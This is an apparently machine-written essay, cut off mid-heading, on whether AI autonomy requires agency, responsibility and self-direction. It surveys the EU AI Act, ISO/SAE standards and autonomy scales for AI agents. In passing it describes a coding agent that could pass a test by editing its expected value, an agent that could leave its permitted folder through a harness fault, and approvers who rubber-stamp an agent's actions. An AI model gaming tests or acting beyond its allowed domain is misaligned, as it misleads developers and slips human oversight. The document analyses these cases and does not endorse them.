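# Definitions of autonomy for AI systems: whether agency, responsibility and self-direction are all required

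## The claim that autonomy needs agency, responsibility and self-direction

Autonomy means self-rule. Philosophers use the word for people who govern their own lives, and political writers use it for regions and institutions that make their own rules. Engineers use it for machines that work with nobody at the controls, such as driverless cars, and lately for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that write software or carry out other long tasks on someone's behalf. Some critics argue that no such machine is autonomous, however long it runs alone, because it does not really act, bears no responsibility and pursues goals that other people gave it. Their argument relies on a definition under which an artificial system is autonomous only if it has agency, responsibility and self-direction.

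Call this the three-condition definition. It bundles three claims:

- Nothing is autonomous unless it has agency, the capacity to act (on demanding accounts, to act intentionally and for reasons).
- Nothing is autonomous unless it is responsible for what it does.
- Nothing is autonomous unless it directs itself.

People usually conclude that present AI agents lack at least one of agency, responsibility and self-direction, and so are not autonomous, whatever their makers call them.

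Willison (2025), a programmer, mentions the three ideas together in the blog post *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, remarking that humans form their own goals, act autonomously to achieve them and take accountability for their decisions, and that AI agents, despite the name, do none of this. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, reports that many philosophical traditions treat agency and autonomy as linked traits of responsible persons. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, holds that agency involves an intention of one's own, an internal picture of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. On Rehak's account, anything that has agency is already responsible, so saying that autonomy requires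 responsibility adds nothing to saying that it requires agency. Anyone who thinks autonomy requires agency but not responsibility needs a less demanding definition of agency.

### What "only if" commits the claim to

*The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) gives the usual definitions. A condition is necessary for something if its absence guarantees that thing's absence, and sufficient if its presence guarantees that thing's presence. Having four sides is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, since a trapezoid also has four sides. Swartz lists seven conditions for being a square, including straight sides and equal angles, that are each necessary and together sufficient.

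Outside geometry, such lists are easy to get wrong. Swartz takes an example from a philosophy textbook, whose author listed five conditions for hearing music from a Walkman and thought they were sufficient together. Swartz's students kept adding conditions, such as that the listener must not be deaf and that the tape must not have run to its end. One of the original five, good batteries, isn't necessary, because a Walkman needs only a source of power and can also run off a mains adapter.

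The list of conditions for autonomy could be wrong in two ways. It may leave out a condition, such as freedom from manipulation by others. It may also include one that isn't required. The familiar cases of autonomy are all adult humans, so agency, responsibility or self-direction may be present in every one of them and still be replaceable by something else.

If A(x) means "x is autonomous" and G(x) means "x has agency", the first claim is that, for every x, if A(x), then G(x). On the standard reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* sets out, a conditional is false only when its if-part is true and its then-part is false. So a single x that is autonomous and lacks agency would refute the claim, and no other kind of example would. A young child is not a counterexample, because it acts, and so has agency, but does not yet govern its own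 life, and so lacks autonomy. A coffee machine is not one either, because it has neither.

It is hard to find a counterexample to this definition that both sides accept as autonomous. Suppose somebody says that a warehouse robot that has sorted parcels unsupervised for a month is autonomous but lacks agency. A defender of the definition can deny that the robot is autonomous. Observing it for another month would not settle the matter, because the two disagree about what "autonomous" means.

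The definition is also harder to defend than the conclusion that AI agents are not autonomous. The definition is wrong if any one of its three conditions is unnecessary, but the conclusion follows if just one is necessary and AI agents lack it. Even if a critic showed that autonomy does not need responsibility, the conclusion would still hold if autonomy needs self-direction and AI agents lack it.

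A necessary condition for something also need not be a component of it. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses the sentence "If Audrey wins the race, we will celebrate". If nobody celebrates, one can infer that Audrey did not win, but celebrating is not part of winning and does not help bring it about. Responsibility could be necessary for autonomy in the same way, as a consequence of a being governing itself. Its absence would then be evidence against autonomy, but making a system answerable would not make it more autonomous.

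### How an AI agent works, in one run

Willison gathered 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter before he settled on a definition in September 2025: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself, so an ordinary program called the harness does that for it. The harness lists the tools the model can use, carries out each request to use one, and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The words "to achieve a goal" indicate that the loop has a stopping condition.

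A hypothetical example illustrates agency, responsibility and self-direction. An online shop has a function that calculates the price of an order. A test checks that three items at 10.00 each, less a 10 percent discount, come to 27.00. The test fails, so a developer starts a coding agent and tells it to fix the problem.

1. The harness puts together a text. It holds standing instructions from the agent's maker and from the shop (work only in this folder, never touch the live database), a list of tools (read a file, edit a file, run the tests) and the developer's request.
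2. The model responds with a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the result, which is that the test expected 27.00 and got 29.00.
3. The model requests the file that contains the pricing function. The function takes the discount off the first item only.
4. The model requests an edit that takes the discount off every item, and the harness saves it.
5. The model requests the tests again. The pricing test passes, but a refund test that used to pass now fails. To find the refund on one item out of three, the refund code subtracts the price of two items from the price of three, and somebody had once knocked off a further 1.00 to make up for the faulty discount.
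6. The model requests an edit that removes the extra 1.00, then the tests once more. Everything passes.
7. The model produces a short summary and requests no tool. The harness treats this as the end and stops the loop. It would also have stopped at a fixed limit, say fifty rounds, with the tests passing or not.

Nobody told the agent to look at refunds or approved its individual edits, and the developer may have been away while it worked. But the developer chose the task, and the shop and the maker chose the tools, the folder and the limit.

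Willison considered adding "set by a user" after "goal" but decided against it, because in some products one model now sets the goal for another, a sub-agent. The coding agent could have handed the refund problem to a second model with new instructions. That second model would have worked towards a goal that no person had written, though the goal would still have come from the developer's request.

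None of this settles whether the program has agency. Spiegel distinguishes two uses of "agent". In computing, an agent is anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them, with goals set from outside. In philosophy, an agent has its own intentions and goals and has deliberated about them. The coding agent was built to be an agent in the first sense, but the claim that it is one in the second sense needs an argument.

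### From cities to persons to machines

The Greek *autonomia* joins the words for self and law. Greek writers usually used it for cities that made their own laws, but *Autonomy* (2001) notes that the chorus in Sophocles's *Antigone* applies it to the heroine, who has buried her brother against the king's order. *Stoic Autonomy* (2003) traces the word's later use. Renaissance and early modern writers revived it for political communities, and disputants in the church used it for reformed congregations that had thrown off the popes' authority. Kant then applied it to individual rational persons, each their own lawgiver. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, people did not widely think of autonomy as something a person has until the Enlightenment.

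The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomous people as governing themselves by considerations and desires that are in some sense their own and do not simply come from outside. Most theories require competence, meaning rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which often means that people can reflect on their desires and endorse them. The entry also separates an ideal of autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches, from "basic" autonomy, the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. Any plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as having it, so basic autonomy cannot require agency or self-direction in a sense so strict that ordinary people lack them.

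The word has a different history in engineering. Rehak's account begins with conveyor belts and robot assembly lines, where designers fixed both the goal and every step towards it. "Autonomous" meant that a system had more flexibility over the steps, while the goal still came from outside. Rehak therefore prefers the term "automated driving" to "autonomous driving". Spiegel reports a similar objection from philosophers. "Automaton" shares its first half with "autonomy", but its second half concerns movement rather than law, so an automaton moves by itself under rules that somebody else wrote. Spiegel herself doubts that the boundary is absolute, since learning algorithms work more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does.

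The two senses need separate names. *Operational autonomy* is carrying out a task without human intervention, whoever set the task. *Self-governance* is acting on one's own ends or rules. The coding agent had operational autonomy from the developer's request to the final summary, but nothing in the run required self-governance. Conversely, a trainee surgeon whose teacher watches and corrects every cut has very little operational autonomy while operating, but is as self-governing as any other adult.

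### Directing oneself, and answering for it

Self-direction can be divided in a similar way. The agent exercised self-direction over means when it went from the pricing code to the refund code, since it was choosing how to reach a goal that someone else had set. Self-direction over ends is choosing, revising or rejecting the goals themselves. The developer had this kind, since she could have decided the discount scheme was not worth keeping, deleted the test and spent the afternoon on something else.

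Actual runs can blur the line between choosing means and choosing goals. The agent could have made the first test pass by changing the expected price from 27.00 to 29.00. This looks like a choice of means, because the instruction, taken literally, allows it. But the developer wanted correct prices, so an agent that only makes the test pass has in effect replaced her goal with another. It would still be odd to call that self-rule, since a clerk who misunderstands an order has not chosen a purpose of his own.

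"Responsible" is more ambiguous, because it has three senses that everyday speech runs together. A power cut can be causally responsible for the loss of an unsaved file, but nobody blames it. A developer who notices that code miscalculates refunds and releases it anyway is morally responsible, which means that blame is fitting. A shop that overcharged its customers may be legally responsible, or liable, which means that the law makes it answer for the harm, here by paying them back, even if everyone there took reasonable care.

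The definition's second claim, that autonomy requires responsibility, means different things depending on the sense of "responsibility". If it means causal responsibility, the claim excludes nothing of interest, since the coding agent plainly causes changes in the shop's files. If it means legal responsibility, a statute that moved liability from a system to its owner would end the system's autonomy without changing how the system works, which is a strange result. Anyone who uses this claim to argue that AI agents are not autonomous therefore needs the moral sense, in which being responsible means being an appropriate target of praise or blame.

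### What kind of definition it is

How to judge the three-condition definition depends on what its defenders are using it to do. Hitchcock, in *Definition*, distinguishes three acts of defining: reporting what a term means in existing use, stipulating what it will mean in some context, and using the definition to advocate a position.

A definition that reports usage is true or false depending on how people use the word. The three-condition definition fails as a report on English at large, because people say "autonomous vehicle" and understand one another. But Hitchcock cautions that an apparent counterexample may belong to a different sense of the word, which helps the defender. Someone who objects that a definition of "clock" includes sundials may have in mind a sense that requires clockwork, while the definition reports a sense that does not. Similarly, the driverless car may belong to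 the operational sense of "autonomy". The three-condition definition would then report only the self-governance sense, and counterexamples would have to come from that sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a descriptive definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. A claim about what autonomy requires has to be intensionally adequate, so a coherent description of a machine that nobody has built could refute it.

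An author may stipulate that, throughout a book, "autonomous" means having agency, responsibility and self-direction. This stipulation can be wise or unwise, but it is neither true nor false, so no counterexample can refute it. It also proves very little, because "AI agents are not autonomous" would then mean only that they lack at least one of the three, which the author would still have to show.

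People who say that machines are not *truly* autonomous are usually recommending a use of the word. Hitchcock points out, in connection with "true freedom", that insisting on the adjective proves nothing and that such a definition needs a defence. The defence has to come from the consequences of adopting the definition. One of his examples is a rule that counts a school as segregated when more than 80 percent of its pupils belong to one minority race. One can fairly ask whether the rule leaves out schools at 75 percent that a court would condemn, and a dictionary can't answer that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related method, explication, which keeps the central uses of a term and changes others for some purpose. Someone defending the definition this way would have to show that reserving "autonomous" for beings with agency, responsibility and self-direction does some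 good, for instance that people then trust machines to the right degree or blame the right party when something breaks. Surveys and experiments are relevant to that defence, but would not be relevant to a bare stipulation.

An engineering committee may stipulate in a technical standard that "autonomous" means working without supervision, but people will still associate the word with its older meanings. Hitchcock calls the resulting confusion impact equivocation. In measurement theory, for example, a "reliable" test is one that gives the same result each time, so a bathroom scale that was never set to zero can be reliable and still get everyone's weight wrong. Someone who takes "reliable" to mean accurate will be misled. A buyer makes the same kind of mistake on hearing that a coding agent is autonomous and assuming that it has its own purposes or will take the blame for a bad refund, even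 if the manual defines the word correctly on its first page.

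## Autonomy as operation without human supervision

A machine has operational autonomy when it does its work without a person stepping in. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from robotics, where autonomy broadly means "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time". They define an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed it to run without involving its user. Neither definition refers to blame or to where the goal came from. The coding agent that repaired the shop's prices had plenty of operational autonomy.

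The main appeal of defining autonomy as operation without human supervision is that people can check for it. If a coding agent's harness keeps a log, the developer can see whether anyone approved an edit and how many rounds the agent ran before a person typed something. She can't tell from a log whether the agent acted for reasons. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether a warehouse robot has agency can still agree that it ran for a month without anyone intervening.

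Operational autonomy also comes in degrees, which developers can adjust. They can make the harness wait for approval before every edit, only before deletions, or never. Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision and can change while the model, the tools and the surroundings stay the same. Operational autonomy differs in this respect from moral responsibility, which nobody knows how to adjust by changing a program's settings.

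Regulators can write rules based on whether a program operates without human supervision. For example, a rule that a person must approve every payment above a certain sum is easy to write and enforce. A statute covering only programs with intentions of their own would be hard to apply until philosophers agreed on which programs have them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue for treating autonomy as a matter of degree. Without gradations, the same standard applies to a program that follows a fixed workflow and one that acts independently, and it will be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

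The drawback of defining autonomy purely as the absence of supervision is that very simple machines qualify. A smoke alarm can run for years on one battery without an operator. Supporters of the definition can accept that the alarm is highly autonomous at a trivial job. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs to add another condition, and the official texts differ over what to add.

### What the laws and standards require

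The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system. Article 3(1), reproduced in full in the law firm CMS's *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, describes a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so learning while in use is optional. It has explicit or implicit objectives, for which it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions that can affect physical or virtual surroundings.

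*Recital 12*, one of the introductory notes to the Act, explains "levels of autonomy" as AI systems having "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and capabilities "to operate without human intervention". "Some degree" requires more than zero independence but gives no figure. The definition applies regardless of whose objectives the system pursues. The coding agent satisfies it, as would a spam filter that had learned from examples and only sorted mail.

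The EU AI Act does not separate autonomous AI systems from others, because every system that meets its definition of an AI system has some autonomy. The law firm CMS reads this definition, in Article 3(1), as committing the legislature to the bare minimum. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying the definition mechanically and call for assessing each system's characteristics. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the definition authoritatively.

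Other official definitions focus even more narrowly on supervision. BSI (2024), the British standards body, drafted a vocabulary for future flight that treats autonomy as a characteristic represented by a scale of human oversight and control. The EU's new machinery rules define "autonomous mobile machinery" as machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work, within its operating area, "without permanent interaction of an operator". The glossary entry *autonomous systems*, from the Bavarian digital transformation research institute bidt, points out a flaw in the EU definition. If a driverless tractor's obstacle sensor failed, the tractor would no longer count as autonomous, though it would be more natural to say that it was no longer safe.

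#### The ISO/IEC definition and changing one's own goal

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary published in 2022, requires much more than running unattended. As bidt quotes it, the standard defines autonomy as the characteristic of a system that can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without "external intervention, control or oversight".

Because the standard's definition uses "or", a system that can change its domain of use on its own qualifies as autonomous even if it cannot change its goal. Suppose the coding agent could give itself access to the shop's accounting folder, with nobody able to stop it, and went on fixing prices there. It would be autonomous in the ISO/IEC sense, though its goal was still the developer's. If it could change neither its goal nor its domain of use, it would not be autonomous in this sense, even if it ran unsupervised for a year.

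The definition also concerns what a system can do, whether or not anyone has permitted it. An agent that could leave its folder because of a fault in the harness would count, as would one whose maker let it act freely. So the standard covers something close to self-direction over ends, but it does not require self-governance, since an agent can leave a folder without acting on rules of its own.

#### Why SAE avoids the word

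SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes the best-known levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. Its *J3016* (2018) lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term.

Most of SAE's objections to the word "autonomous" concern confusion. Researchers in robotics and AI had long used it for systems with "the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently". Casual use then stretched it to cover everything a system does, until it meant the same as "automated". This broader use also hides whether a vehicle relies on outside parties, for instance to collect its data. SAE would call such a vehicle cooperative. People also disagree about which vehicles the word covers. Some people use it only for level 5, others use it for every level, and some state laws apply it from about level 3 upwards.

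SAE's remaining reason is one the critics also give. In law, autonomy is the capacity for self-governance, and SAE denies that even the most advanced driving systems have it, because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Their obedience does bear on self-direction, but running on algorithms proves little by itself, since a system that does so might still be able to set its own goals.

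The April 2021 edition still advised against the word "autonomous". The technically equivalent ISO/SAE document, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), also lists it as a deprecated term. A standards catalogue now marks that document as due for revision. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) summarises the objection as one about precision, because the public, the industry and state laws all use the word differently, and engineers automate a task rather than a vehicle. Nicols, describing the engineers' view, told SAE's magazine *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2022) that the word could suggest a car with its own decision-making process, almost a kind of self-governance.

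#### Autonomy for humans only

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, went further than SAE in its 2018 *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems*. The group understands autonomy as people's capacity to set their own norms and choose their own purposes. It concludes that only human beings are autonomous in the ethical sense, and that the word is a misnomer for any artefact, however advanced.

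The group's conclusion that no machine can be autonomous is stronger than the three-condition definition, under which a future machine could qualify by meeting the conditions. The group argues that autonomy involves self-awareness and living by one's own reasons and values. This excludes present machines if they lack these things, but excluding all machines also requires the claim that no machine could ever have them.

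The table shows what each text requires of a system before it counts as autonomous, or as having some autonomy.

| Text | Agency | Responsibility | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) and *Recital 12* | No, though the system must infer its outputs | No | Over means, to some degree |
| EU machinery rules, as quoted by bidt | No | No | No |
| Draft flight vocabulary, BSI | No | No | No |
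| ISO/IEC 22989, as quoted by bidt | No | No | Over the goal or the domain of use |
| Robotics sense, as described by SAE International | Only the ability and authority to decide | No | Over means |
| Legal sense, as described by SAE International | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, as self-governance |
| European Group on Ethics, 2018 statement | Yes, acting on reasons and values | Not part of the definition | Over ends |

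No text in the table requires all three conditions, and none explicitly requires responsibility. This shows that the difference in definitions is not simply one between philosophers and engineers. It does not refute the three-condition definition, because defenders can reply that most of these texts define a different sense of the word. Critics who say that AI agents are not autonomous because they serve other people's goals can cite SAE, but none of these definitions supports the claim that AI agents lack autonomy because nobody can blame them.

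### Three scales for AI agents

Lawmakers can leave "levels of autonomy" vague, but developers need specific levels to decide what an agent may do alone. Several researchers have proposed some, often modeled on SAE's levels of driving automation.

SAE J3016 classifies driving features by whether the human or the system steers and brakes, watches the road, and takes over when something fails. Its definition of the driving task excludes deciding whether, when and where to go, so even a level 5 car, which can drive anywhere a skilled human driver can, need not choose its own destination. SAE allows that some advanced systems may also select destinations, but in accordance with purposes that a user or dispatcher has defined. At level 5, the highest level, the system is therefore completely self-directed in how it drives, but humans still set its purposes.

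SAE also says that the manufacturer assigns a level to express the role the design gives the person, and that the level does not measure anything. Someone who falls asleep in a level 3 car is still, in SAE's terms, the user who is supposed to be ready to take over. A level 4 car with a test driver at the wheel is still level 4. The numbers are only names, so SAE rejects "level 2.5" and does not regard level 4 as better than level 3.

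#### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues also define their levels by the person's role. They illustrate all five levels with the same agent and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

1. As an *operator*, the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code.
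2. As a *collaborator*, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted, and they divide the work. The user might keep the data analysis and hand over the reading, and can take over any part at any time.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives advice while the agent plans and carries out the work. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
4. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it needs a password, gets stuck or is about to do something consequential.
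5. As an *observer*, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

The user here is whoever issues the initial request, which in a system of several agents is often another agent. If the coding agent had handed the refund problem to a second model and checked each of its edits, the second model would have had little autonomy on this scale, even with no human watching either of them. *Recital 12* concerns human involvement, so under it the pair would have had a good deal of autonomy.

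#### Six levels of oversight

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE levels to AI agents in general. They replace the driver with a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts, although they allow that another AI system may sometimes exercise control. At A.0 the system can act only as the principal dictates. At A.1 it automates one task, and at A.2 several, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take over. At A.3 it handles most tasks alone but needs the principal's input on critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. At A.5 it does everything without oversight or control.

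They use SAE's numbering but don't adopt its caution about ranking the levels. On their account, more autonomy means less frequent or weaker oversight, and so a greater need for safety measures. They consider A.5 undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably does what people intend.

#### Five degrees of control over the program

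*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model determines what the program does, and illustrates each level with a line or two of code. In a "simple processor", the program prints the model's output and then continues in the same way whatever the output was. In a "router", the model's output decides which of two paths the program takes. In a "tool call", the model chooses a function and the values to run it with. In a "multi-step agent", the model also decides whether the program runs another step. In a "fully autonomous agent", the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

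"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users cede control, and that a system free to write and run any code could override human control altogether. It also argues that systems that leave people some control have a better balance of risk and benefit.

### The coding agent on each scale

In the shop example, the developer asked for a repair and the agent made it without any approvals along the way. It is somewhat unclear where this case falls on each scale.

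On Feng and colleagues' scale, the developer's role depends on what the harness would have let her do, which the record of the run does not establish. She behaved like an observer, but that level is for agents that give users no means of involvement except an off-switch. If the harness would have stopped for her approval before deleting a file, she was an approver, even though no such request came up. If she could have typed a correction halfway through, the product also has something of the consultant level.

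The agent best fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level A.4, because it did everything alone within set limits. It used tests to check its work, and it could act only inside its folder and for up to fifty rounds. Someone could argue for A.3 if they count releasing the new code to customers as part of the task, because people still made that critical decision.

The model chose the tools, the order and when to stop, so Mitchell and colleagues would class the agent as multi-step. But the model also wrote a new version of the pricing function, which the tests then executed. The top level is described as "Model creates & executes new code", and under that wording an agent that makes an ordinary bug fix is fully autonomous. Elsewhere the paper adds "beyond predefined constraints" to the definition, which would move the agent back down a level because it stayed in its folder.

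The scales diverge further in two variations of the example. In the first, the developer must approve every edit before the harness saves it. In the second, a script replaces the coding agent. Each night, it sends the day's complaints to a model and files the summary, with nobody watching.

| Case | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run as told | Approver or observer | A.4, perhaps A.3 | Multi-step or fully autonomous |
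| Approval before every edit | Approver or lower | A.2 | Multi-step or fully autonomous |
| Nightly summary script | Observer, on user involvement alone | A.1 | Simple processor |

Requiring approval for every edit lowers the agent's autonomy on the two scales that consider oversight, but not on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because the model still directs the loop and writes the code. The nightly script runs without user involvement, so it is highly autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition, but it ranks lowest on Mitchell and colleagues' scale because the model doesn't influence what the program does next.

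The choice of definition matters for policy because people can agree to oppose full autonomy but disagree about which systems have it. Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable except under strict conditions. A ban that used Mitchell and colleagues' wording for their highest level, without the phrase about constraints, would cover coding tools that fix pricing errors. A ban on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level A.5 would cover only systems over which nobody has any oversight or control. A ban on Feng and colleagues' observer level would be broader than the A.5 ban but narrower than the first, and a maker might escape it by adding a button that lets the user reject a step.

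### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

The term "autonomous" is confusing partly because it describes two things at once. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) lists the idea that autonomy has a single dimension as one of the myths. It distinguishes self-sufficiency, a system's ability to take care of itself and its task, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. In the robotics usage that SAE describes, autonomy has the same two parts, the ability to make decisions and the authority to make them.

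Suppose the shop tests two agents on a hundred old bug reports. The first resolves 95 correctly without help, but the harness holds every edit until the developer clicks "approve". The second can edit anything at any time, and resolves 40. Rated out of ten, the first agent gets 9 for self-sufficiency and 2 for self-directedness, and the second gets 4 and 7, so both average 5.5. Yet the shop could reasonably give the first agent more freedom, and should restrict the second before it does any damage. The average doesn't show whether an agent has more freedom than it can handle, which is what the shop most needs to know.

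The published scales weight these axes differently. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability, so their roles mostly concern self-directedness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's top level combines the axes by requiring a system to be able to perform all tasks and to do so without oversight. A system that operates without oversight but fails at half its tasks has no obvious place on their scale.

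An agent that may edit any file can be highly self-directed in this sense and still have no control over its goal. Adding Bradshaw and colleagues' axes to the scales therefore makes them more informative about operational autonomy, but the scales still do not measure self-governance.

Neither axis measures how much harm a system can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat this as a separate dimension called efficacy, and contrast a program that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions. They grade efficacy from E.0 to E.5, according to how much a system can change its environment and whether that environment is simulated, affects the outside world only through people, or is physical. The coding agent would gain efficacy if the shop let it write to the live database, even if it still needed the same approvals. This case doesn't fit neatly into the grid, because a database that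 charges real customers is not simulated, needs no human go-between and is not a physical space.

### What can be measured

Most published tests of AI agents set tasks and count successes, which measures something closer to self-sufficiency. Feng and colleagues mention OSWorld, with 369 tasks on ordinary computer programs, TheAgentCompany, with 175 tasks like those done by employees of a software firm, and DiscoveryWorld, with 120 tasks in scientific discovery. An agent's score on these tests shows what it can do, but not how much a person must be involved when it is in use, because that depends on how its developers have set it up.

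METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a time horizon for new systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It does not measure how long the model can run unattended or how independently it works. A task that takes a person four hours may take a model twenty minutes, and a company that uses a model with a very long horizon can still require a person to approve each step.

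Inspecting an agent's code is a cheaper way to assess its autonomy. A reader of the harness can find the round limit and the points at which the program waits for a person. Feng and colleagues accept this as a first step but object that it misses how the user and the agent actually interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation" instead:

1. The evaluators set a pass mark, T, and run the agent on the tasks with no user involved. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is at the observer level.
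2. If it falls short, a standby user, who may be a person or another AI agent, joins in as an approver. The user records every contribution.
3. If the agent still falls short, the user does more in each round, first as a consultant and so on down the scale, until the agent reaches T.
4. The evaluators assign a level from the record of what the user had to do.

An agent at the operator level would need five rounds, so evaluators can save effort by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down.

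The procedure produces a number that laboratories could compare, but it is not clear that the number measures autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it. They define autonomy by how developers have designed an agent to operate, whereas the test finds the least help the agent needs to succeed. If the coding agent could pass every task alone, the test would place it at the observer level, even if its developer sells it with an approval step that the evaluators had switched off. The result also depends on the pass mark, T. An agent that completes 80 percent of every group of tasks alone, and 95 percent with approvals, is at the observer level if T is 75 percent and at the approver level if T is 90 percent.

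SAE avoids this problem by basing a feature's level on the manufacturer's design intention, because it holds that no complete set of tests could conclusively establish the level. Outsiders then have to rely on the manufacturer's word. Feng and colleagues want a third party to check an agent's level. A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. A government institute, a nonprofit or a company would run its own private tests and issue a certificate. The certificate would cover only one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after giving the coding agent a new database tool.

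Even a good certificate would describe the supervision a design provides for, which may be more than anyone gives. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping, in which people who have stopped paying attention approve actions they have not read, as an open problem at the approver level. The shop's log might show that the developer approved forty edits in an afternoon, but it would not show whether she read any of them. If she didn't, the agent was in practice working without supervision, like the level 3 car whose driver has fallen asleep.

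## Whether an autonomous system must be an agent

The argument that autonomy requires agency has two premises: to be autonomous is to govern one's own actions, and only agents act. It follows that only agents can be autonomous. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise or show that "action" changes its meaning between the two.

Defining autonomy as government of one's own actions fits people well, since a person governs her life by acting, but it fits machines less easily. A program that runs for a month without human input has operational autonomy, whether its outputs are actions or merely events. Autonomy also has a biological sense, which *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) describes as self-regulation, an organism's ability to keep itself going. Single-celled organisms are autonomous in this sense, but according to the paper, how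 such an organism responds to light depends on its kind, not on anything it has learned as an individual.

If an agent is by definition something that acts, the claim that only agents act is trivially true and doesn't help us find out which things are agents. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) points out that understanding agency and understanding action are parallel tasks, so we shouldn't take either for granted when defining the other. People say that the sun rises without meaning that it does anything. Programmers also use "action" loosely, and Feng and colleagues count clicking a button as an action of an AI agent. The argument that an autonomous system must be an agent fails if "action" covers whatever a program does when the subject is autonomy, but only what someone does for a reason when the subject is agency. A program could then govern its actions in the loose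 sense without performing any in the strict sense. A defender of the argument has to use one sense throughout, and the choice depends on what agency is.

### What makes something an agent

Philosophers often test accounts of agency on the thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature and off again when the room is warm. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) observes that a thermostat takes in information and adjusts its output, yet most people would not want to call it a true agent. The coding agent that repaired the shop's prices is a harder case, and it counts as an agent under some accounts but not others.

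#### Acting for reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception, on which agency is the capacity for intentional action, and a standard theory, on which mental states cause such action. The twentieth-century philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson shaped these ideas. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if one can ask "Why?" of it as a request for the person's reason. Davidson added that the reason, a desire together with a belief, must cause the action. The shop's developer might delete a test because she wants to drop the discount scheme and believes the test serves no other purpose. If that desire and belief caused her to delete it, she acted intentionally on both accounts.

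A thermostat comes on because a metal strip bends in the cold. The bending is a cause, but it is not the thermostat's reason, so the thermostat is not an agent. In its summary, the coding agent may write that it removed the extra 1.00 from the refund code because the adjustment had compensated for a faulty discount. This reads like a reason, but it is much less clear whether the model contains anything that amounts to a belief or a desire, and whether that state produced the edit.

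Dung proposes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that a system has beliefs if its information is sufficiently separate from its motivation, combines with other information, has some internal structure and changes in light of new evidence. On this account, the system acts for reasons if it also reflects on its reasons as reasons and can endorse or revise them. The coding agent plausibly meets the conditions for belief, since it changed its approach after the refund test failed. It is harder to establish that the agent reflects on its reasons, because a model can write an assessment of its reasons that doesn't describe what actually led to the edit. Dung assumes that acting for reasons does not require consciousness, but admits that this is controversial.

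Another objection to the standard conception, raised by Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, is that it excludes most animals by requiring beliefs and desires. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) argues that starting from intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. A rival tradition within philosophy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the non-intentional view, holds that authentic agency can arise without prior intentional planning.

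#### Behaviour that goals help to predict

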